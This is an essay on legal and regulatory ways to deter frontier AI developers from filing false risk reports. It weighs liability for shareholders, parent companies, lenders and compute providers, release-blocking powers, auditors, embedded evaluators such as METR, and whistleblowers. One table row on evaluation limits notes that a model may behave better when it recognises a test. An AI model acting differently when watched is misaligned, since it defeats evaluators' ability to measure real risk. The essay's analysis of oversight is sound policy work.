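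Extending liability to another party makes a developer's reports more honest only if that party has money at stake and can observe or control the developer. If the developer's electricity supplier had to pay the other $200 billion, the developer would still expect to lose only $5 billion and would still lie. The supplier couldn't tell honest developers from dishonest ones, so it would charge all of them more.

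An investor that can observe the developer may still choose not to investigate. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of the developer, so it would gain $1 billion from a false risk report, and the law makes it liable for up to $15 billion if the lie is detected. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the fund expects to pay $1.5 billion for a false report, so it would prefer an honest one. The fund thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the report is false. An investigation would cost $30 million and uncover half of all lies, which the fund could then make the developer correct. The fund therefore has a 5 percent chance of finding a lie and being $500 million better off by correcting it. That is an expected benefit of $25 million, which is less than the cost of the investigation, so the fund would not investigate.

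If the fund has to pay for every false report, investigating saves it only $25 million on average, less than the investigation costs. The law could instead excuse a fund that had investigated properly and acted on what it found. Investigating would then save the fund another $75 million, because it would no longer be liable for the false reports it missed, and this would be enough to make it investigate. Negligence has a similar advantage over strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes.

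American securities law has included such a due-diligence defence since 1933. Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares or bonds, are liable to investors for false statements in the registration documents unless they investigated reasonably. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a builder of bowling alleys had gone bankrupt, and the court held its underwriters liable because they had accepted its managers' answers without checking them. After the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2002 following an accounting fraud, investors recovered about $6 billion, nearly all of it from banks that had sold its bonds. The banks had relied on audited accounts, but the judge ruled that this was no defence if they had seen warning signs.

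An underwriter can read contracts and call customers, but an investor checking a risk report would need access to the model, the test results and the staff. A law that required investors to investigate would have to give them that access, perhaps through an independent evaluator. Under such a law, if a careful investor still missed a lie, nobody would pay the damages that the developer couldn't.

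A party that must pay for the harm from a catastrophe, whether or not anyone lied, has a reason to want a safer model but may also prefer that nobody write down how dangerous the model is. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability for harm can create this perverse incentive because society relies on the developers themselves to discover the risks. Extending that liability to investors could give them the same reason to avoid discovering risks.

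### Shareholders

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay any damages the company can't, each in proportion to their shareholding. They argued that some small companies survive only because their victims in effect subsidise them.

Suppose a developer was worth $1.75 trillion when it published a false report, and a court later fines it $200 billion but can collect only $50 billion. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, someone who owned $10,000 of its shares at the time of the report would owe another $857. If the developer had caused a pandemic that cost $16 trillion, the same shareholder would owe about $91,000. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that their rule only moves the limit on liability to the point where shareholders go bankrupt, and most would go bankrupt long before they had paid their part of a pandemic's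 damages. The rule is therefore better suited to fines for false reports than to damages for the largest catastrophes.

Shareholder liability would also affect settlements. In one of Hansmann and Kraakman's examples, a company with $10 million in assets and $50 million of insurance does $150 million of damage. The victim has a two-thirds chance of winning at trial. Because he can collect at most $60 million, a trial is worth only $40 million to him, so he accepts an offer of $45 million. If rich shareholders had to pay the rest, a trial would be worth $100 million and he would refuse anything less.

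The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the standard defence of limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). They argued that if a court could make any shareholder pay the whole debt, every investor would have to watch the managers closely and keep track of the other shareholders' wealth, since a rich investor would owe more if the others were poor. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one. Investors would own shares in only a few companies, because each extra one could ruin them.

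Making shareholders liable in proportion to their shares answers much of this, because nobody pays more when another shareholder goes bankrupt. California used such a rule until 1931, and its companies still raised money. But investors would still have some reason to monitor every company whose shares they owned, which someone with an index fund can't do.

*The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (Grundfest, 1992) argues that, under unlimited liability, investors whom American courts can't reach would pay more for the shares of dangerous companies, because they would never have to pay the damages. Everyone else would sell to them and could then buy contracts that tracked the share price without carrying the liability, so the shares would end up with the people least likely to pay. This seems a real danger for AI, because funds owned by Gulf states have already invested in several developers.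 The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander objected that a state court often has no power over shareholders outside the state, so Congress would have to pass the law.

*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) would avoid these problems by making only the people who control a company liable for the harm it wrongly causes. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. The person in control at the time of the wrongful act would pay, even if they had since sold their shares. To deal with foreign owners, LoPucki would require the ultimate owners of companies doing business in the United States to accept the authority of its courts, and would bar anyone with an unpaid judgment from doing business there.

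Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders could lose more than their shares if the bank failed. Under double liability, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and up to $100 more. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) studied about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. They compared banks in six states that had ordinary limited liability, such as New Jersey, with banks of similar size in neighbouring states that had double liability, such as New York. They counted a bank as distressed if it closed, even temporarily, was taken over by another bank, or had to issue shares to replace lost capital.

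Distress was 29 percent more common among banks with ordinary limited liability than among those with double liability. The difference remained when Aldunate and colleagues controlled for local economic shocks by using nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, as a comparison. In 1928 the banks with limited liability had not borrowed more or kept less cash than the others, so a regulator would have seen no warning in those figures.

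Other studies disagree. Aldunate and colleagues cite Richard Grossman's finding that states with ordinary limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises. Central Banking's *Weaker shareholder liability need not mean more risk-taking, Riksbank paper finds* reports that the end of double liability in Canada did not necessarily lead to more risk, because depositors kept their banks in check. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe could not restrain developers this way, because they have no deposits to withdraw. Aldunate and colleagues' own study seems the most careful comparison, but the bank managers and directors in it typically owned many shares, so double liability threatened the people making the decisions. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary shareholders would restrain managers.

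A modern version of double liability could use the price at which the company issued the shares. It couldn't use their face value, which is now usually a fraction of a cent. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November share sale, so double liability on those shares would increase what a court could collect by up to that amount, without tying up any money beforehand. The law would also have to stop investors from escaping liability by selling when they heard that a report might be false. National bank shareholders who sold within 60 days of a failure, or who sold knowing it was coming, still had to pay. A false risk report may take years to come to light, so the liability should stay with whoever owned the shares when the developer published the report.

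Double liability disappeared soon after 1933. Many shareholders had received demands for money when they were already in financial trouble, although they had no part in running the failed banks. An AI law that made millions of pension savers pay for a lie they couldn't have detected probably wouldn't last either. A more sensible law would apply liability only to large investors and allow them a due-diligence defence. Investors already have to disclose stakes of more than 5 percent in American listed companies, so regulators would have a list of them.

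### Parent companies

A parent company that wholly owns a developer can choose the developer's board, ask to see any test result and pay a large fine. Akey and Appel (2021) note in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that Easterbrook and Fischel thought many benefits of limited liability don't extend to parent companies. A parent already monitors its subsidiary and doesn't have to worry about the wealth of thousands of other shareholders.

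American courts treat a parent company and its subsidiary as separate companies. They can make the parent pay the subsidiary's debts by piercing the corporate veil, but they usually do so only if the parent has abused the separation, for example by committing fraud or mixing the subsidiary's affairs with its own. Choosing the subsidiary's directors and approving its spending are not abuses. Giving the subsidiary too little money to pay its likely debts is rarely enough by itself to make the parent liable.

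The best evidence on parent liability comes from the Superfund law of 1980, which makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for cleaning them up. Federal courts disagreed for years about when a parent counted as an operator. Some required only that the parent could have controlled the subsidiary, or that it actually did, while others required the government to pierce the corporate veil. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in 1998 in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent is now directly liable only if it operates the polluting plant itself, and operating the subsidiary isn't enough, according to Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*. A parent might be liable if one of its own employees ran the plant.

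The decision reduced parents' liability in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Akey and Appel used this difference to study chemical pollution from 1994 to 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent in different regions and controlled for changes over time in the use of each chemical.

| Outcome | Change where parents' liability fell |
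|---|---|
| Toxic waste released into the ground | Up 5 to 9 percent |
| The same, for plants with a listed parent | Up about 17 percent |
| Changes to production processes that reduce pollution | Down 15 to 17 percent |
| Output and employment | No clear change |
| Ground pollution from plants without a parent company | No clear change |

The last row makes it less likely that a local boom or a change in public attitudes caused the increase. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts. Judgment-proofness theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

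The plants report their own pollution, so the figures depend on their honesty as well as their care. A plant can be fined for a false report but not for reporting high emissions, and in an audit most industries' figures were within 3 percent of the auditors' own. Reports of high emissions might still help the government in a later clean-up case. Once parents had less to fear from such cases, their subsidiaries had less reason to hide emissions, so a small part of the increase could be due to more honest reporting. The fall in process improvements suggests that much of the increase was real.

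Companies have long used subsidiaries and contractors to limit what they might have to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman quote the tobacco company Philip Morris, which said it created a holding company to "better insulate each business" from the others' liabilities. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors transport its crude oil. A rule that made only parent companies liable would encourage companies to use contractors instead. To avoid this, the rule would also have to cover companies that hire contractors to do dangerous work.

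Parent liability would affect AI developers very differently, depending on who owns them:

- Alphabet develops its Gemini models inside Google, which also owns most of the group's valuable businesses. A court could collect a great deal without reaching the parent.
- If xAI is a separate subsidiary of SpaceX, parent liability would add the rocket and satellite businesses to its reachable assets. LoPucki's rule would also reach Elon Musk if he controls the group, although much of his wealth is in SpaceX shares, which the same scandal would damage.
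- A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. After a restructuring in October 2025 it owned about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so it could add little after a disaster. Microsoft could add a lot but does not control the company.
- The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board has no financial stake in the company. Making it liable would add almost no money and might scare off the independent people it needs.

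Formal control of OpenAI and Anthropic rests with bodies that have little money of their own, while the companies' wealthy investors have limited control. Making parents or controllers liable would have the most effect at a company like xAI. It would have much less effect at the other two unless large investors were also liable, with a defence for those that had investigated.

A parent probably shouldn't have that defence when it owns all or nearly all of a developer. It keeps the whole gain from a lie, and it can order its subsidiary to set up an honest reporting system. If it were liable only when it knew of the lie, its directors would avoid learning about it. European competition law already treats parents this strictly. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2009) that the Commission can fine a parent for a wholly owned subsidiary's cartel without proving that the parent knew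 about it. The parent can avoid liability only by showing that the subsidiary decided its own conduct in the market.

The American reporting laws don't go that far. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act includes affiliates' revenue and AI spending when deciding whether a developer is large. A start-up with no revenue would therefore count as large if its parent's group had more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. But this does not by itself make the parent liable for the start-up's fine.

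### Lenders

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that making a bank share the liability of a dangerous company it finances can cause more accidents, even though the bank has money and can refuse to lend.

Suppose a company will be worth $3.6 billion if nothing goes wrong, and it owes a bank $1.1 billion. An accident would do $40 billion of harm. The bank has first claim on the assets, so after an accident it would be repaid in full and the owner would lose $2.5 billion. As in the earlier examples, if the owner spends x million dollars on care, the probability of an accident is 1/(10 + x). The owner spends $40 million, which leaves a 2 percent chance of an accident.

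If the law makes the bank pay the other $37.5 billion, the bank will demand extra interest to cover that risk. An accident takes everything the owner has, so the bank can collect this interest, and reduce what the owner keeps, only if there is no accident. With less to lose, the owner takes less care, so the bank has to charge still more. In this example, the extra interest settles at about $990 million.

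| The bank's position | Owner's spending on care | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Not liable | $40 million | 2.0% |
| Fully liable, but can't see how careful the owner is | $29 million | 2.6% |
| Fully liable, and can see and insist on care | $190 million | 0.5% |

If the accident would do more than about $49 billion of harm, a bank that couldn't see the owner's precautions would refuse the loan, because no interest rate would cover its risk. Such refusals would stop some reckless projects but also some worthwhile ones.

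Pitchford found that partial liability works best. Suppose the owner has another $1.1 billion outside the company, and the bank is liable for only that amount. The bank would ask him to pledge the money instead of charging more interest. He would then have $3.6 billion to lose, so he would spend $50 million on care, and the probability of an accident would fall to 1.7 percent. Requiring him to invest the $1.1 billion in the company in place of the loan would have the same effect. Making the bank fully liable would raise the probability back to about 1.9 percent.

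Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, objected that Pitchford treats the owner's wealth as fixed. A bank facing full liability might look for a richer owner who could pay for an accident, which would remove the conflict between safety and compensation. In their model, full liability is best if the bank can see both the company's profits and its precautions. If the bank can't see the profits, full liability leads it to lend too little, and partial liability is better.

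The result also depends on competition between banks. Pitchford (2001) later accepted that the harmful effect is smaller when lenders have bargaining power. edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* explains that a bank with few competitors may respond to greater liability by lowering its interest rate, so that the borrower has more to lose and takes more care. This exception probably doesn't apply to frontier developers, because they can choose among many investors. Che and Spier also found that lender liability worsens the incentive problem.

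Making a bank liable for a developer's false risk report creates the same danger. A bank that couldn't check the report would charge more interest, leaving the developer's shareholders with less to lose if the state caught them lying. A due-diligence defence would reduce this problem, because a bank that investigated would owe nothing and would need to recover only the cost of the investigation.

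American courts applied the Superfund law to lenders, with confusing results. The law exempted lenders that held a claim on a property only to protect their loan and took no part in managing it. In the *Mirabile* case (1985), three lenders had financed a polluted site or the paint company that used it. The court held only Mellon Bank liable, because its staff had set up a reporting system and made regular visits. In *Maryland Bank and Trust* (1986), a bank became liable after it took over a polluted farm and kept it for nearly four years.

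The widest rule came in *Fleet Factors* (1990). An appeal court said that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough that it could have influenced how the borrower handled its waste, even if it never did. The judges expected lenders to inspect borrowers' waste systems and insist on proper standards. The Environmental Protection Agency feared that lenders would instead stop lending to risky companies, and in 1992 it issued a rule that protected them unless they actually took part in management. A court struck down the agency's rule in 1994 because Congress had not given it the power to make one, but in 1996 Congress put similar protection into law.

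*Mirabile* offers the most useful warning for AI, which is that a cautious lender will avoid inspecting a company if doing so can make the lender liable. An AI law should instead protect a lender that asks for a developer's test results, reads them and reports a lie. Lenders should be a lower priority than shareholders, however, because frontier developers have raised much of their money by selling shares or notes that convert into shares.

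### Compute providers

Cloud companies rent developers the chips they use to train and run their models. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and it can often measure how much of their capacity the customer uses. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 percent of their capacity. The customer would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the FRONTIER bill treats a model as a frontier model. The provider could work this out without seeing the model. It would be less sure whether the customer was training a model or answering users' questions, though the pattern of traffic between the chips offers some evidence.

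A compute provider could help expose a hidden training run, or a developer that described a much larger model as a minor update. It could do almost nothing about a developer that reported a 1 percent risk as 0.1 percent, because it usually can't read the customer's data or tell what the model can do, and it wouldn't see the researchers' private estimate of the risk.

Proposals for cloud companies would mostly require them to identify customers and keep records. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to keep records of those customers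 and be able to shut down their use of the cluster.

A compute provider can see how much computing power a developer uses, so the law could require each provider to report that figure to the regulator and fine it for a false one. The regulator would have to add up the figures from different providers, because a developer that divided its work among three of them might stay below a reporting threshold at each. A provider should have to pay for a developer's false risk estimate only if it knew the estimate was false or ignored clear evidence, such as records that contradicted the published report. Wider liability would mostly raise prices, as it would if applied to the developer's electricity supplier.

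Such records are less useful when a developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, because the provider and the developer belong to the same group. Inspectors would then have to check the chips or the electricity use directly.

Many compute providers also own part of their customers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and has long supplied its computing power. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. An equity stake may give the provider better access to information about the developer, but it also gives the provider a share of any profit the developer makes by lying about risk.

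Suppose a provider makes $6 billion a year from a developer's purchases, and an honest report of high risk would reduce them by 10 percent for one year, costing the provider $600 million. At a 10 percent detection probability, a $6 billion penalty would offset the gain from keeping quiet about a lie. If the provider also owns 10 percent of the developer, a lie worth $20 billion to the developer gives the provider another $2 billion, and the penalty would have to rise to $26 billion. The provider might still prefer honesty if it feared that a scandal would destroy the value of its stake.

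The FRONTIER text bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. For the same reason, a regulator shouldn't rely only on a compute provider that has a stake in the developer. The regulator would need to inspect the provider's records itself or compare them with evidence from someone else.

The law would also have to decide which investors are close enough to a developer to be liable. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* describes attaching extended liability to a bank's voting shares but not to its non-voting shares. This would match liability to control, but a supplier could avoid liability by giving up its votes, and it would then lose its power to insist on an honest report. Court documents made public in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic without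 any voting rights. It would be better to base a supplier's liability on the size of its stake and the information it can obtain, with the same due-diligence defence as for other large investors.

Suppliers could try to pass the liability back to the developer by contract, with uncapped indemnities like those Anthropic has already given. An indemnity puts the cost where it belongs, on the company that lied, but it is worth little once that company is bankrupt, and the supplier then has to pay. A supplier that understood this would demand access to the test results before signing, or refuse to supply the developer.

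## Sanctions and checks that do not depend on a developer's wealth

A regulator can keep a model off the market without having to collect money from the developer. Better checks make a lie more likely to be detected, so a smaller penalty can deter it. If audits raised the detection probability from 10 to 50 percent, the assets needed to deter a lie worth $20 billion would fall from $200 billion to $40 billion.

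### Delaying or blocking a model

Suppose an honest report of high risk would delay a model by 90 days and cost the developer $20 billion, so the developer reports a low risk instead. If the regulator discovers the lie before release and imposes the same delay, the developer gains nothing from lying, whether it is rich or poor. But it also loses nothing compared with telling the truth, so the delay alone does not deter it from lying.

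The regulator therefore has to make a developer it catches lying wait longer than an honest one. If every 90 days costs $20 billion, a wait of 360 days costs $80 billion. With a 25 percent detection probability, the developer then expects to lose $20 billion by lying, the same as it would lose by being honest, and no court has to collect a fine. With a 10 percent detection probability, the wait would have to be 900 days.

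A long wait can cost a developer far more than a fine, because it takes away future profits that a court can't seize. The threat is weaker against a company that is about to fail, and it is useless if no one discovers the lie until the catastrophe happens.

### When regulation should replace or join liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation using four considerations. Liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about their risks. It also usually costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't tell who hurt them.

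Developers could not pay for the damage from an AI catastrophe, which is a strong reason to regulate them, and supervising a handful of frontier developers should be fairly cheap. The main argument for liability is that developers know more than the regulator. Honest risk reports would weaken this argument by giving the regulator some of the developers' knowledge.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Suppose two companies each have an accident probability of 1/(10 + x) if they spend x million dollars on care, as in the earlier examples. One could do $10 billion of harm and has $6.4 billion in assets, while the other could do $2.5 billion of harm and has $1.6 billion in assets. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it has to require the same care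 from both.

| Rule | Care by the more dangerous company | Care by the safer company | Average cost of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | $69 million | $69 million | $148.1 million |
| Strict liability alone | $70 million | $30 million | $143.8 million |
| Both, with $40 million of care required | $70 million | $40 million | $142.5 million |

The efficient amount is $90 million for the more dangerous company and $40 million for the safer one. Under liability alone, both spend too little. If the regulator also requires both to spend at least $40 million, the safer company spends the efficient amount, and the threat of liability still makes the more dangerous one spend $70 million. If neither company had any assets, liability would have no effect, and the regulator should require $69 million.

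### Proposals to let the US government block a model

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. Unless it stated otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs.

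A developer that ignored an order would owe up to $10 million a day, or up to $900 million over 90 days, which is less than a twentieth of a $20 billion gain. The bill's prison sentences of up to 10 years for people who wilfully violate an order would probably deter more.

However, a false report would not by itself justify an order. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and lift the order once that risk had passed. A developer that lied might therefore wait no longer than an honest one. Congress could fix this by adding a minimum delay for any developer that knowingly files a false report.

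Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the company and its models. The company could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect its independence.

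The bill follows a framework that Anthropic published in June, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's support for such powers seems limited. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing Punchbowl, reports that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power in a bill those senators were negotiating.

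Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a release, as Hashim and colleagues note. If the regulator is timid or slow, a dangerous model would then stay off the market until approved, rather than going on sale because the government failed to block it. But a slow regulator would also hold up safe models.

A ban on release alone would leave the developer free to use the model internally. Suppose the developer stands to gain $20 billion, with $5 billion coming from selling the model sooner and $15 billion from using it to build its successors. Blocking the release would remove only the $5 billion. The FRONTIER text covers internal use, but Anthropic's draft, as Tom's Hardware describes it, concerns releases.

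Internal use is becoming more valuable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

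### Whether the government would use its powers

A developer may not believe that the government would ban a leading national company's best model for a year, especially if Chinese developers were close behind. If the developer thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the regulator would impose the 360-day wait if it caught a lie, and that it would otherwise impose the usual 90 days, the detection probability needed to deter the lie rises from 25 to 40 percent.

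The US government has shown that it will restrict a leading company's models for a short time. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model on June 12, less than two weeks after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that this forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. A 19-day ban makes the threat of another short one believable, but it is weak evidence that the government would keep a model off the market for a year.

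A regulator also needs the skill to know when to act. Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California has to get better at evaluating models. Even skilled supervisors can hesitate to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

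### What auditors and evaluators can verify

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such state requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The FRONTIER text would require a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate and report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

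Under that text, victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. This limit probably does little to weaken deterrence, since a small verifier would be judgment-proof anyway. It would have more to fear from losing its licence, which could happen if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

Some evaluators already work inside the companies. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff in October. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential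 information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of compliance with the safety framework | Whether the developer ran the tests it promised | Whether those tests cover the right dangers |
| Embedded evaluator | Whether the public report matches internal records and staff estimates | Whether those estimates are right, or what staff never wrote down |
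| Independent test of the model | Whether the model can do something dangerous | How likely it is to do so in use, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Employee's disclosure | What managers knew when they published the report | Whether the employee's own estimate is right |

An evaluator with inside access can find what a public report leaves out, as happened with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was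 low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone would have missed how close the figure was to 2, though this does not prove that Anthropic lied.

METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk was very low, and for counting a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from other sources. An outside reviewer can therefore find weak arguments and wrong counts, but it could not have shown that the true risk was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent.

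Evaluators with deeper access seem to face heavier redaction. METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR saw far more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) explains that what companies consider trade secrets can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

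Redaction matters less for deterrence if the regulator can see the unredacted report. The FRONTIER text would give the Commerce Department and the attorney general the verifier's full report on request. Without such a law, Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, as Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Even deep access leaves gaps. For the November assessment, METR worked from records and interviews rather than trying the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

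Nobody has measured what share of false risk reports evaluators would catch. If employees already exposed 10 percent of them, an evaluator would have to catch about 44 percent of the rest to bring the total to 50 percent. That is ambitious, but evaluators are cheap compared with a bond. METR's team did the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. At $1 million per person-year, a hundred times that effort would cost about $53 million, while the three-year bond in the earlier example would cost an honest developer $7.5 billion.

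### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories they audited also polluted less.

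The FRONTIER text would forbid developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but developers would still choose the auditor and could hire a more lenient one next time. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on all developers. However, there are few qualified evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI already both work with METR. Repeat checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, because a second auditor could rerun a developer's tests but not measure the risk itself.

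An evaluator can be dependent without being paid. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it will disagree in public. But an evaluator that had to prove a developer had told a lie worth $20 billion would be under much more pressure, and the developer could respond by ending its access. A legal right of access would remove that threat. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the company's arrangement with METR as a way to be publicly accountable, and the company plans to propose by December 15 how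 governments could support such evaluators.

### Employees who expose a lie

Employees can reveal problems that an auditor doesn't think to ask about. Suppose ten researchers know that their company reported a risk of 0.1 percent after they had told it 1 percent, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of telling the regulator. There is then a 40 percent chance that at least one of them does. If better whistleblower protection doubled each person's chance to 10 percent, the total would rise to 65 percent, and the assets a developer must have for penalties to deter a lie worth $20 billion would fall from $50 billion to $31 billion. A developer could respond by telling fewer people. If only three knew, the chance of detection would be 27 percent even with the better protection.

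California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but this protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that a company has broken the law.

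Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an employee to report a risk if they own $20 million of the company's shares and a scandal could halve the price. Rewards can help. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds studied in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Thirty percent of California's $1 million fine would be only $300,000, so a reward large enough to matter to a well-paid researcher would have to come from public funds or a fee on all developers, which would also mean that the developer's own assets no longer limited its size.
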